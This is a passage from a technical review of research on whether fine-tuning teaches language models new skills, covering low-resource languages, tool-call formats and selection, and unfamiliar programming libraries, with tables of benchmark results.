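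Grammar did help with other tasks. In one, Gemini had to pick the real Kalamang sentence over a scrambled copy. Its accuracy rose by up to 3 points when the example sentences came with a long list of the language's grammatical features, such as whether it has definite articles.

The ranking is the same for other languages. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on Manchu, a critically endangered language of north-east China. Dictionary entries raised its score on chrF (a version of chrF++ that compares only characters) from 21.7 to 32.7. Similar sentence pairs added another point, and grammar added hardly anything. The team also enciphered the Manchu text so that the models couldn't recognise any words from pre-training, and concluded that most of the performance came from the material in the prompt.

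These findings all concern prompting. Aycock and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but only on sentence pairs, so their results don't show whether a model could learn Kalamang by training on the rest of the book.

### Two attempts from 2026

Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, trained on the book indirectly. They started with about 50,000 tokens of grammar and examples. A model split this text into units of one piece of information each and wrote 16,000 practice questions that each drew on a few units. Qwen3-8B answered every question with the relevant units in its prompt. The team then trained the same model to give the same answers without the units.

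This raised its chrF score for translation into English from 15.9 to 24.5 without the book in the prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether that equals the score with the book in the prompt or falls short of it. The model wrote its own training answers, so whatever Kalamang it gained must have come from the book. It took thousands of examples to move part of the book's information from the prompt into the weights. Asawa and colleagues also tried LoRA, which did worse than training all the weights.

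*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer a stronger case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 23,600 sentence pairs from four varieties of Romansh, a Romance language of Switzerland, and seven other languages. The training prompts included dictionary entries, similar sentences and sometimes grammar. In tests without these aids, the model's chrF score from Romansh into German was 46.4, up from 21.5 before training. On two varieties of Romansh not in the training data, the score rose from 24.1 to 42.4. The researchers conclude that SFT stored the language in the weights.

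Another of their experiments suggests that the base model could already handle much of this Romansh. They trained it by reinforcement learning, where the model sees no correct translations and only receives a score for each of its own attempts. In one run without the reference material, it still reached 41.5 on two of the four Romansh varieties. Training on scores teaches vocabulary very slowly, so the model had probably learned some Romansh in pre-training or could work it out from Italian and French, much as models do with Interlingua, and its starting score of 21.5 understated what it could do.

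The SFT model also got worse at using reference material for most unrelated languages. With a full set of dictionary entries and examples in the prompt, its score for translating into Wolof fell from 15.1 to 4.8, and into Kachin from 17.7 to 1.3. Almost any text in the Latin alphabet would score above 1.3 by chance, so the model may often have failed to produce a translation. Kalamang was an exception, with its score rising from 25.6 to 28.6, but the version trained by reinforcement learning with reference material reached 34.6.

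### Scripts that break into bytes

Visser's grammar spells Kalamang in the Latin alphabet, so every model already had tokens for its letters and syllables. Models lack such tokens for many other languages. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in a large sample of text. In English, many of these are whole words. If a script hardly occurs in the sample, the vocabulary has no entries for it, and the tokeniser falls back on the bytes that computers use to store each character, with one token for each of the 256 possible bytes.

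Millions of people in eastern India speak Santali, which is written in the Ol Chiki script. Each Ol Chiki letter takes three bytes, and the first two are the same for every letter. When each byte becomes a token, two tokens out of three carry almost no information, and the model has to learn to tell letters apart by the third before it can learn words. With DeepSeek's tokeniser, a Santali text takes about twelve times as many tokens as its English translation.

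Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, tested 20 languages on three small chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The task was to assign a short text to one of seven topics, such as health or travel. The team had 701 labelled training texts for each language and 204 for testing. A program that always chose the commonest topic would get 25% right. The table gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the five languages in rare scripts, and for Wolof, which uses the Latin alphabet:

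| Language | DeepSeek 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santali | 17 → 24% | 15 → 27% | 33 → 61% |
| N'Ko | 14 → 32% | 13 → 27% | 13 → 25% |
| Tamasheq | 12 → 31% | 16 → 29% | 15 → 46% |
| Tigrinya | 19 → 46% | 17 → 39% | 36 → 63% |
| Dzongkha | 13 → 50% | 13 → 63% | 13 → 68% |
| Wolof | 39 → 66% | 44 → 69% | 44 → 63% |

N'Ko, a West African language with its own script, stayed close to the 25% mark on all three models. Santali did the same on two of them, but on Gemma-2 it did nearly as well as Wolof. Gemma-2's tokeniser uses only about five times as many tokens for Santali as for English, and the model was already somewhat above the 25% mark before training. Li and colleagues found that, across the 20 languages, fine-tuning tended to fail where the tokeniser produced mostly bytes and the model was also bad at predicting text in the language. In those cases the models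 began to overfit very early, fitting the training texts without improving on new ones.

The selection view predicts roughly this result, since fine-tuning worked best where the model already knew something. But fine-tuning had very little chance to teach a language in this experiment. With seven topics, each label carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information, so all 701 labels together carry less than 2,000 bits. The Klingon training in *ConlangBench* used whole sentences as outputs, which carry far more.

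The training method was also very limited. IA3 leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a multiplier for each of certain internal signals. A 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly half a million of these multipliers, compared with tens of millions of parameters for a rank-16 LoRA adapter. Because IA3 can only rescale signals the model already produces, it is close to selection by design. Li and colleagues found IA3 more effective than LoRA in preliminary tests, but they ran the full comparison only with IA3.

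But the number of trainable weights can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues cite earlier results for XLM-R, an older multilingual model, which scored 23% on N'Ko and 25% on Santali after all its weights were fine-tuned on the same task. When the earlier researchers gave XLM-R new tokens for N'Ko and continued its pre-training on N'Ko text, its accuracy after fine-tuning rose by 17 points. So XLM-R could learn the language, but it needed usable tokens and more text than a few hundred labelled examples provide.

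Prompting appeared to do much better, but it hardly required the model to read Santali. LLaMA-3.2's score rose from 15% to 51% when the prompt included one similar Santali sentence with its English translation. A search program picked this sentence from the training data because it shared words with the test sentence. Sentences that share words are often about the same topic, so the model could answer from the English translation. When the example was chosen at random, the model scored 18%.

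### What plain text adds: Basque

If a few hundred labels are too few and a corpus helps, perhaps models learn languages only from plain text. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) separated training on plain text from training on instructions for Basque. Basque has about a thousandth of the web presence of English, but much more text than Kalamang. The team had 3.5 billion tokens of it. They also had an English chat model generate a million instructions with answers, then translated these into Basque with a model they had already trained on the Basque text.

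They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on different combinations. This table gives the average score on 14 Basque tests, followed by the scores on two of them, one of grammar and one of knowledge about the Basque Country:

| Training added to the base model | Average | Grammar | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 74.1 | 43.7 |
| Basque instructions | 52.9 | 84.1 | 43.0 |
| Basque text | 61.4 | 92.5 | 65.7 |
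| Basque text and English instructions | 60.9 | 91.3 | 63.5 |

Training on instructions in Basque raised the model's grammar score by 10 points, more than half the gain from Basque text. Only the text improved its knowledge of the Basque Country, probably because the instructions were translated from the output of an English-language model, which also determined their topics.

The comparison isn't quite fair to SFT, since there was seven times as much text as instructions. Still, the Basque instructions came to about 500 million tokens, several hundred times the size of LIMA's dataset. Llama-3.1 could also already write faulty Basque, so some of the gain in grammar may be elicitation.

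Basque speakers also compared the models' answers, with 1,680 people giving nearly 13,000 judgements. The team had trained two models from Llama's chat version, both on Basque text, but one with English instructions and the other with Basque instructions. The two received almost the same rating (1,038 and 1,050, a difference within the margin of error), while the chat version without further training got 722. These results fit the selection view, since a model that has learned Basque from text apparently needs no demonstrations in Basque to act as an assistant in that language.

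Training on more text can still fail. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, adapted three older models, Llama 2, MPT and Phi-2, to five languages including Hausa and Burmese. In nearly all their tests, prompting the original model worked better than continued pre-training or instruction tuning. The trained models more often gave answers in the wrong form and were worse at predicting text in the language, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. Sainz and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained their chat model on Basque text alone. It scored 942 in speakers' evaluations, about 100 points less than when they mixed in instructions.

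### Is this still supervised fine-tuning?

Defenders of the selection view can fairly attribute most of the learning in Basque to continued pre-training. Training on Basque text raised the average by 13 points, while training on Basque instructions added 4.5, and those instructions came from a model that had already learned from the text. A fluent Basque chatbot is therefore not proof of what SFT can teach.

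But the study suggests that the boundary between the two stages has little effect on what a model learns. Training the base model on Basque text first and English instructions afterwards gave an average of 60.88, and training it on both mixed together gave 60.89. What the model learned depended on whether the training data contained Basque, and SFT data can contain it too, as the gain in grammar from instructions alone suggests.

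The objection is also weak against the Kalamang results. Aycock and colleagues trained Llama on about 1,200 demonstrations for five passes, using a small adapter and computing the loss only on the translations, which is SFT on any definition. The resulting model translated poorly, but it could translate words that the original model couldn't. They couldn't have trained on billions of tokens of plain text, the usual approach, because they could find only about 3,300 Kalamang sentences with English translations.

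## Tool calls and their formats

Marks and colleagues gave the syntax of tool calls as their example when they allowed that fine-tuning can teach new capabilities. A tool here is any program that a model can use by writing a request to it, such as a search engine or a phone's calendar. However, a format for calling tools may have only a handful of arbitrary symbols, far fewer than the thousands of arbitrary words in a language.

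Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions*, a guide for developers, includes a simple example. The developer puts a schema, or structured description, of each tool in the prompt. The schema for a map tool gives its name, `show_map`, a description ("Shows a location on the map") and the one argument it needs, a piece of text called `query`. If the user then writes "Show me the Eiffel Tower", the model should name the tool and fill in the argument. Developers have several ways of writing this:

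| Format | The call |
|---|---|
| JSON | `{"name": "show_map", "arguments": {"query": "Eiffel Tower"}}` |
| Python | `[show_map(query="Eiffel Tower")]` |
| FunctionGemma | `call:show_map{query:Eiffel Tower}` |

FunctionGemma, a small Google model, also puts special markers around the call and around the text inside it. An ordinary program reads the call, opens the map and returns a short result, perhaps just a confirmation. The model can use this result to reply to the user.

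Training might teach a model the syntax of a tool call, which tool suits a request, what to put in the arguments, or when not to call a tool. Most benchmarks mark the whole call right or wrong, so a single score combines all four skills.

### Separating format from ability

*Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026) describes software for running models on chips made by Tenstorrent. To show that training works on these chips, Moritz and Dong fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 11,300 examples from ToolACE, a public collection of tool calls. Each example lists some functions and gives the right reply, which is either a Python-style list of calls or a statement that no function applies. Only the reply counted towards the loss.

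They tested the model on 1,240 questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. These are the percentages it got right:

| Type of question | Base | Base, lenient marking | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool offered, one call needed | 59.0 | 67.8 | 84.8 |
| Several tools offered, one call needed | 63.5 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| One tool offered, several calls needed | 58.0 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
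| Several tools offered, several calls needed | 49.5 | 70.5 | 86.5 |
| No suitable tool | 94.2 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Average | 64.8 | 75.8 | 88.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the score from 64.8% to 88.5%, a fair comparison because both figures come from the same prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 91.0% with a prompt that matched its training format, but the gain from 64.8% to 91.0% includes the effect of the better prompt as well as the training.

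To measure how much of the gain came from format, Moritz and Dong regraded the base model's answers, accepting any list of calls and deleting placeholders it had copied from the template. They report that this raises the base model's score to "at most" 75.8%, but they don't state which prompt produced that figure. By this measure, format explains no more than 11.0 of the 23.7 points, and at least 12.7 came from something else.

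Not all of that remainder reflects ability, though. Lenient marking still counted an answer as wrong if it was in prose or ran past the 1,024-token limit before reaching the call. The base model also had only one attempt at each question. In training, the loss on held-out examples fell from 0.448 to 0.302 in the first 25 steps, after roughly 1,150 examples, and only to 0.252 in the remaining 275 steps. Such a quick drop fits a model that could already nearly produce the right replies, although loss usually falls fastest at the start anyway.

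Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, applied the same check to a model with a more extreme format problem. They trained LoRA adapters for several small chat models on about 21,000 conversations, some from a simulated office they built and the rest from public collections. Before this training, BFCL's parser couldn't find a call in any answer from Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, so the model scored 0% on every type of question that needed one. Most of its answers were prose, typically with the call in a block of Python code. On the questions that BFCL's designers wrote, it scored 24.7% with lenient marking and 74.5% after fine-tuning. Format therefore accounts for about a third of the gain.

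Some of the other two thirds may also be due to format. On questions that needed several calls, the score rose from 12.0% with lenient marking to 78.0% when one tool was on offer, and from 6.5% to 74.5% when several were. Before training, the model tended to write a single call or a loop. A loop is a sensible way to repeat a call in Python, so even the lenient parser may have scored a difference in style as a lack of ability. The trained model also answered more of these questions with a call (86 to 97%, up from 60 to 68%), which is more a change of habit than of skill.

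### How a model loses a format and gets it back

Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026), in *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, tracked a tool-call format through two stages of training. They wanted a small model that could handle requests in Tajik. Their starting point, LFM2.5-2.6B-Base, called tools well in English but badly in Tajik. They continued its pre-training for three passes over about 1.5 million Tajik web documents, then fine-tuned it on 176,532 conversations. About 40% of these contained tool calls, with the conversation machine-translated into Tajik, 35% contained tool calls in English, and the rest were general instructions in Tajik.

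The test had 145 requests that needed a call, in English and in machine-translated Tajik. Strict marking accepted only the model's own format, a Python-style list between two special markers, while lenient marking accepted any structured call. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers:

| Stage | English, strict | English, lenient | Tajik, strict | Tajik, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
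| Before training | 76.6 | 76.6 | 20.7 | 31.7 |
| One pass over Tajik text | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Two passes | 0 | 10.3 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Three passes | 0 | not measured | 0 | not measured |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2 | 77.2 | 64.1 | 64.1 |

Every checkpoint from continued pre-training scored zero in both languages. Before training, 154 of 174 English answers contained the marker that opens a call. After one pass over the Tajik text, only one did, but 107 contained something like a JSON call. The model had apparently fallen back on a format common on the web and stopped using markers that nobody could guess.

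Training on the plain text also removed part of the skill, since lenient marking recovered less than half of the original English score after one pass and even less after two. A decoding mistake may have added to the damage. It turned one of the team's own datasets, which made up 4 to 6% of the corpus, mostly into gibberish.

One pass of fine-tuning brought English back to its original level and raised the lenient score in Tajik to twice the base model's. The model regained its English rather than learning something new, and the team didn't test whether it would have done so without English examples in the mix. The Tajik result is a real improvement over the base model, but it can only be attributed to both stages together, because the team didn't try fine-tuning alone.

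The study also does not show how a model first learns a call format. The paper describes the starting model as a pre-trained release without instruction tuning, but it also attributes the call format to post-training. The model writes special markers in 154 of 174 answers, so its training evidently included tool calls.

Kovalenko and Redchych offer a cleaner test of whether SFT can teach new syntax, because they invented the syntax they tested. A model normally makes one call, waits for the result and copies what it needs into the next call. They let the model write several calls at once and refer to results that didn't exist yet. For example, `$1.events[0].id` means the identifier of the first event that call 1 returns. Although the prompt included a sentence about this option, Qwen3-4B, a chat model, never used it before training. After training, it solved 99.4% of office tasks in this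 mode and needed 41% fewer turns than when it made its calls one by one.

However, a few worked examples in the prompt might have achieved much the same. The new skill was also narrow. The trained model rarely used references on another benchmark, NESTful, where later calls often need a number that an earlier call computed. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to their training data, which only showed references to identifiers and addresses.

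### When one format drives out another

A model can learn one syntax so thoroughly that it stops using others. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 128,000 examples with calls in JSON. The model's score on ACEBench, a benchmark that requires Python-style calls, then fell from 27.2% to 2.1%. Its overall score on BFCL also fell, from 47.3% to 44.6%.

The team concludes that the model had overfitted to JSON. Sampling many answers to each question didn't fix this, but the team didn't mark the answers leniently, so it isn't clear how many were good calls in the wrong format. Either way, the training hadn't given the model a general skill at calling tools. It seems to have selected JSON as the model's response to any list of tools, whatever the prompt asked for.

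SFT doesn't always have this effect. Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on answers from a larger model, which reasoned in writing before each call. This version scored 28.7% on ACEBench, slightly above the model's score before fine-tuning. Perhaps reasoning in writing first helped the model take account of the format specified in the prompt. The team's own method, which trains the model to match the larger model's probabilities and then adds reinforcement learning, reached 53.0%.

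This result also limits what we can conclude from the ToolACE experiment. Moritz and Dong trained and tested their model on Python-style lists, so their test couldn't have revealed a collapse in JSON.

### Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

Base models already seem to be good at picking a tool. With lenient marking, Qwen3.5-9B-Base got 67.8% of questions right when it had one tool and 72.0% when it had to choose among several. The questions differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model that struggled to choose should have done clearly worse on the second set. Google's *FunctionGemma model card* reports a similar result for a model with only 270 million parameters, which scored 61.6% with one tool and 63.5% with several. On requests from real users, however, its score fell from 36.2% with one tool to 25.7% with several.

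This is unsurprising, because the schema tells the model what each tool does. A model that can match "Show me the Eiffel Tower" to "Shows a location on the map" is using the reading ability it gained in pre-training.

Fine-tuning still helped FunctionGemma considerably. Google trained it on requests for seven phone functions, such as turning on the flashlight, adding a contact and creating a calendar event. *FunctionGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, reports that accuracy on held-out requests rose from 58% to 85%. This isn't comparable with the ToolACE result, because Google had already trained the model that scored 58% to call functions. It had already learned the syntax, so the gain must have come mostly from something else. Google doesn't break down the errors, but seven such different functions should be hard to confuse, so the arguments are a likelier source of errors. For example,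 to create an event for "lunch tomorrow", the model has to work out tomorrow's date from the date in its prompt and write it in the format the phone expects.

Some tool choices depend on information that isn't in any schema. Ji (2026), in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, gives the model two search tools, one for Google and one for a company's internal documents. The question "What is the reimbursement limit for travel meals?" should go to the internal documents, but FunctionGemma often picked the wrong tool or offered to discuss the policy. After eight training passes over half of a small dataset, it followed the company's rule for choosing between the tools when tested on questions it hadn't seen. Ji gives no accuracy figures and doesn't try putting the rule in the prompt. Stating it there in one sentence might have been enough, which would mean the model lacked information rather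 than a skill.

Arguments have similar hidden conventions. After fine-tuning, the Tajik model named the right function in 88.0% of calls, and most of its remaining errors were wrong argument values. Some of these values were marked wrong only because the model copied the user's spelling. The test's correct answers kept place names such as "New York" in English, while the translated requests spelled them in Cyrillic. Kovalenko and Redchych describe an English equivalent, in which a user writes "Chi-town" and the correct answer is "Chicago, IL".

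A model can't deduce such conventions if the schema omits them, but it can learn them from examples. It learns only the conventions those examples contain. Kovalenko and Redchych's examples were all in JSON, and after fine-tuning on them, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on calls with JavaScript argument types fell from 66% to 52%.

### Tools as new words

A name like `show_map` indicates what the tool does. Two methods remove that clue by representing each tool with a new token added to the model's vocabulary. The token didn't exist during pre-training, so it has no earlier meaning for fine-tuning to select.

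ToolkenGPT, a method from 2023, freezes the model and trains only the vectors of the new tokens. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal state h with a vector w for every token in the vocabulary V:

p(t) = exp(w_t · h) / Σ_{v∈V} exp(w_v · h)

Training adjusts w_t until the tool's token is likely where the training examples use it. When the model produces that token, the system shows it examples of the tool in use, and the model fills in the arguments as ordinary text.

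Since h doesn't change, a new vector can only pick out situations that the frozen model already represents differently. ToolkenGPT is close to neologism learning, which also trains a vector for a new word. It fits "new labels for old concepts" better than Klingon does.

ToolGen (2024) is harder to explain this way. It adds a token for each of more than 47,000 tools and trains the model itself. The model first learns to produce each tool's token from its documentation, then from users' requests, and finally to carry out whole tasks. Afterwards it can choose a tool without schemas in the prompt, so its weights have to store what each token stands for. The system fetches the tool's documentation only after the model has chosen the tool, and the model reads it to fill in the arguments. Singling out one of 47,000 tools takes about 15.5 bits, and nothing in pre-training links a particular token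 to a particular tool.

Learning a separate token for each tool resembles learning vocabulary more than learning a format. A trained model can use its tool tokens for requests it hasn't seen, just as a model that has learned Klingon words can use them in new sentences. It can't use a token for a tool that was missing from its training, because it hasn't learned what that token means. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a new token's initial vector to the average of the vectors for the words in the tool's name, which gives the token some of their meaning. An unseen programming library poses a similar problem, though its names are more informative and its rules more complicated.

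### Knowing when not to call

Fine-tuning often makes models worse at recognising that no tool fits. Kovalenko and Redchych tested Qwen3-4B on 240 BFCL requests that came only with unsuitable tools. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly declined 213 of them.

The first training mix made the model fail to call a tool for 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. In 255 of those cases, the model denied having the needed tool, even though it was in the prompt. The mix included about 780 public conversations with stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Tests on office tasks did not reveal the problem.

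When the researchers filtered out the refusals, the model went back to calling tools when it should, but it declined only 180 of the 240 unsuitable requests. Every public conversation left in the mix included a call, so the model had learned to use whichever tool was closest in topic. When asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that computes the internal rate. When asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it looked up "Lion" as if it were a gene variant's identifier.

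Adding tasks in which the necessary tool was missing didn't help, and the model again declined 180 of the 240 requests. Adding 1,500 near misses, which are requests paired with related but unsuitable tools, raised that number to 215, about as many as the original model declined. The researchers generated candidates automatically, gave them to the original model, kept only those it declined, and used its answers as the training targets. The near misses stopped the other training data from overwriting judgement the original model already had, rather than teaching it something new.

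Training on near misses also made the model act without confirmation more often. In a simulated shop whose tools were not in the training data, it made 64 purchases, cancellations or refunds without asking the user to confirm. The model trained without near misses made 24, and the original model made 7.

The other studies fit the idea that whether a model still declines when no function applies depends on its training data. Moritz and Dong trained on ToolACE, which includes such cases, and their model declined about as often after training as before (95.0% and 94.2%). Saidzoda and colleagues kept only conversations with at least one call, and their model's success at declining fell from 62.1% to 31.0% in English. In Tajik it fell from 31.0%, with lenient marking, to 6.9%. They suspect the filter caused the drop but haven't retrained the model without it.

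A call can also be unnecessary because the model could answer by itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that chat models often use a calculator for trivial sums. They recorded the internal state of six models just before each answer and trained a linear classifier to predict from it whether the model would fail without a tool. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may rely partly on how hard a question looks, but the information it used was present before the model wrote anything.

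The models didn't act on this judgement about when to call a tool, and SFT didn't reliably change that. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 900 examples of when to answer directly and when to call, and later on 6,000. Calls per task rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 and then to 1.00. When they instead used the classifier to choose an opening sentence for the model's answer, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by less than one point. The selection view seems to predict that SFT is good at bringing out a judgement like this, but here supplying the opening sentence worked better.

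Fine-tuning therefore most clearly teaches the syntax of tool calls, along with local conventions such as a company's search rule or the expected spelling of a city. Models mostly learn to match requests to tools in earlier training, and they can easily lose the ability to decline. But a call format is a weak counterexample to the selection view because it contains so little information. FunctionGemma's format fits on one line, which a developer could put in the prompt. The meanings of 47,000 new tokens would be much harder to supply that way.

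## Programming libraries the model has never seen

A programming library is a collection of functions that other programs can call. To use one, a model has to know which function names exist, as with ToolGen's 47,000 tool tokens, but also what each function accepts, what it returns and how the functions work together. Testing is simple because a computer can run the model's code.

The strongest reply from defenders of the selection view is that libraries also come with documentation, which a developer could have put in the prompt. If the model then writes correct code, they can argue that it could already program with the library and only lacked information about it. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of documentation, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, documentation usually helped less than fine-tuning. In the other, documentation raised scores from almost zero to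 over 70%, and fine-tuning without documentation achieved almost nothing.

### Documentation without examples

*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two Python libraries that first appeared in 2024. ndonnx has 179 functions for building numerical models in a standard format called ONNX, and numba-cuda has 725 for running Python code on graphics processors. Experienced programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with about nine tests per task. On average, an ndonnx task needs about five of the library's functions, and a numba-cuda task needs about seven.

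The team gave each model the full specification of every function that the task needed, including its arguments and a description of what it does. This is more help than a model would get in practice, where nobody knows in advance which functions a task will need. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B's pass@1 on numba-cuda rose only from 8.13% to 13.10%. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, went from 30.0% to 39.0%. The specifications helped more with ndonnx, where they raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 15.9% to 30.4%.

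Two mistakes by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B show how a model can fail with the right information in front of it. One task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. The prompt described `ndonnx.multiply`, which needs at least one input in the library's own array type, and `ndonnx.asarray`, which converts ordinary arrays to that type. A correct solution converts the array first:

`ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)`

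The model skipped the conversion and wrote `ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)`. Neither input had the required type, so the program stopped with an error. The model may have treated `x` as an ndonnx array because the task description only had the words "an array". But the prompt listed the conversion among the functions needed for the task.

The other task was to divide one array by another and use a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The function `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)` returns `a` where the condition holds and `b` elsewhere, and it needs all three arguments. The model caused an error by calling it with only the condition, although its next line used the function correctly. NumPy, the most common Python library for arrays, has a `where` that accepts a condition alone and a `multiply` that accepts ordinary arrays. In both mistakes, then, the model seems to have followed NumPy's usage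 despite the documentation.

The similarity to NumPy also makes it harder to say what the models knew beforehand. Zhang and colleagues gave three small models the name of each function and asked for its signature, the list of its arguments. On a single attempt, no model got more than 0.2% of ndonnx signatures or 7.3% of numba-cuda signatures exactly right. But an exact match is a strict test, and a model can guess a lot about ndonnx from NumPy. Even without documentation, about three quarters of the models' calls to ndonnx named functions that exist. For numba-cuda the figure was 92%, probably because the package took over code that had long been part of an older library, Numba. So ndonnx is the better test of learning something unfamiliar, though neither library was entirely new to the models.

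### Training data that the model writes itself

Companies often have private libraries with few example programs to train on. Zhang and colleagues therefore had each model write its own training data from the specifications, using a method they call PriCoder:

1. The system picks one to five functions and shows the model their specifications. A function that already occurs in c accepted examples gets the weight 1/(c + 1)^0.7, so one that occurs in ten examples is about a fifth as likely to come up as one that occurs in none.
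2. The model writes a realistic programming request and a solution that uses these functions.
3. Once there is a stock of examples, the system shows the model two or three of them and asks it to combine them into a more demanding request, again with a solution. Two thirds of the final examples come from this step.
4. The system checks that the code is valid Python, runs it against at least three tests that the model has written, and asks a model to judge whether the request makes sense and the solution fulfils it. It discards every example that fails a check.
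5. The team fine-tunes the model on the requests and solutions, without any documentation in the prompt.

Each model was fine-tuned with a rank-16 LoRA adapter for one pass over 20,000 examples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda.

The model wrote every training answer itself, so a defender of the selection view can correctly say that it could already produce each one, given the specifications and enough attempts. But the training set also contained information from outside the model. The specifications described the functions, and the test runs showed which of the model's guesses about them worked. Most of its attempts were wrong, and running the code eliminated between 56% and 85% of the ndonnx examples that had passed the check for valid Python.

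Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on examples it wrote directly from the documentation, without combining or checking them, raised its numba-cuda score only from 16.0% to 17.9%. With the combining step added, the score reached 28.5%. The full method, which also checks the examples, reached 35.6%.

### The same examples in the prompt

Specifications are only one kind of reference material. The team also tried a prompt with worked examples, using a search program to pick the four training examples most similar to each task. This table compares pass@1 for the different kinds of help:

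| Library and model | No help | Specifications in prompt | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4 | 38.1 | not tested | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| ndonnx, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.6 | 18.0 | not tested | 24.1 | 28.7 |
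| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| numba-cuda, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Across the three models and two libraries, fine-tuning added between 13.53 and 31.66 points, depending on whether the models had one, three or five attempts. On pass@1, fine-tuning beat providing the specifications in five of the six cases, even though the fine-tuned models had to identify which functions to use.

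Fine-tuning beat several reasonable prompts, but the results don't rule out a better prompt that would match it. For Qwen, a prompt with four worked examples achieved about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning on all the examples. For Llama, it achieved 38% of the gain on ndonnx and 59% on numba-cuda. Zhang and colleagues never put examples and specifications in the same prompt, which might well have matched fine-tuning for Qwen. They also didn't test a prompt with the whole ndonnx documentation, which would have been a more realistic alternative to training.

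The last column also gives evidence against the reply that a prompt would do as well as fine-tuning. With the specifications in its prompt, DeepSeek-Coder scored 38.1% on ndonnx before fine-tuning and 55.4% after. If fine-tuning only stored the specifications in the weights, it should not have raised this score. Training must have added something that the specifications don't convey, such as when to convert an array or which functions people typically combine.

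Learning the answer format doesn't explain the gains. The tasks for the two libraries look alike, so a model that had only learned to answer in the right style should do better on both. Qwen trained on numba-cuda scored 23.6% on ndonnx, almost exactly its score without training. Training on ndonnx lowered its numba-cuda score from 16.0% to 12.6%.

More training data also helped DeepSeek-Coder, whose pass@5 on ndonnx rose from 33.3% to 50.6% with 1,000 examples (as many as LIMA used), 61.5% with 10,000 and 68.5% with 40,000. Formatting errors in school mathematics had levelled off after about 100 examples, but here the model was still improving after tens of thousands. Removing the training examples most similar to the test tasks made almost no difference, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

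However, the training data has to fit the task. The team also trained models to write each function's source code from its name, signature and description. Although this data describes the library in detail, training on it made the models worse. Qwen's score on numba-cuda fell from 16.0% to 2.4%. The training covered writing the library's functions, which is a different task from calling them.

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, compared prompting and training on a wider range of tasks. They either put 64 or 128 examples of each task in Gemma 3 4B's prompt or trained the model on them, using LoRA or adjusting all its weights. Two of the tasks involved planning, such as finding the moves that rearrange a set of blocks, and both kinds of training clearly beat prompting on them. On labeling words with their grammatical categories, prompting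 did better than training with 64 examples, and training nearly matched it with 128.

The researchers conclude that prompting works for factual knowledge but works poorly for complex skills. The planning results support the claim about skills, although the model had probably seen similar puzzles in pre-training, so some of the gain may come from eliciting an ability it already had. The claim about facts has little support. In the factual tests, they put other questions and answers in the prompt rather than documents containing the answers, and the scores hardly changed.

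When Bohnet and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the model also lost other abilities. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to zero, and it started labelling the words of other tasks' instructions instead of following them. LoRA largely avoided this damage with small datasets. Bohnet and colleagues used a high learning rate when training all the weights, so the damage isn't inevitable. PriCoder's adapters lowered pass@1 on two sets of ordinary Python tasks by at most 6.4 points.

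### Why usage examples help more than signatures

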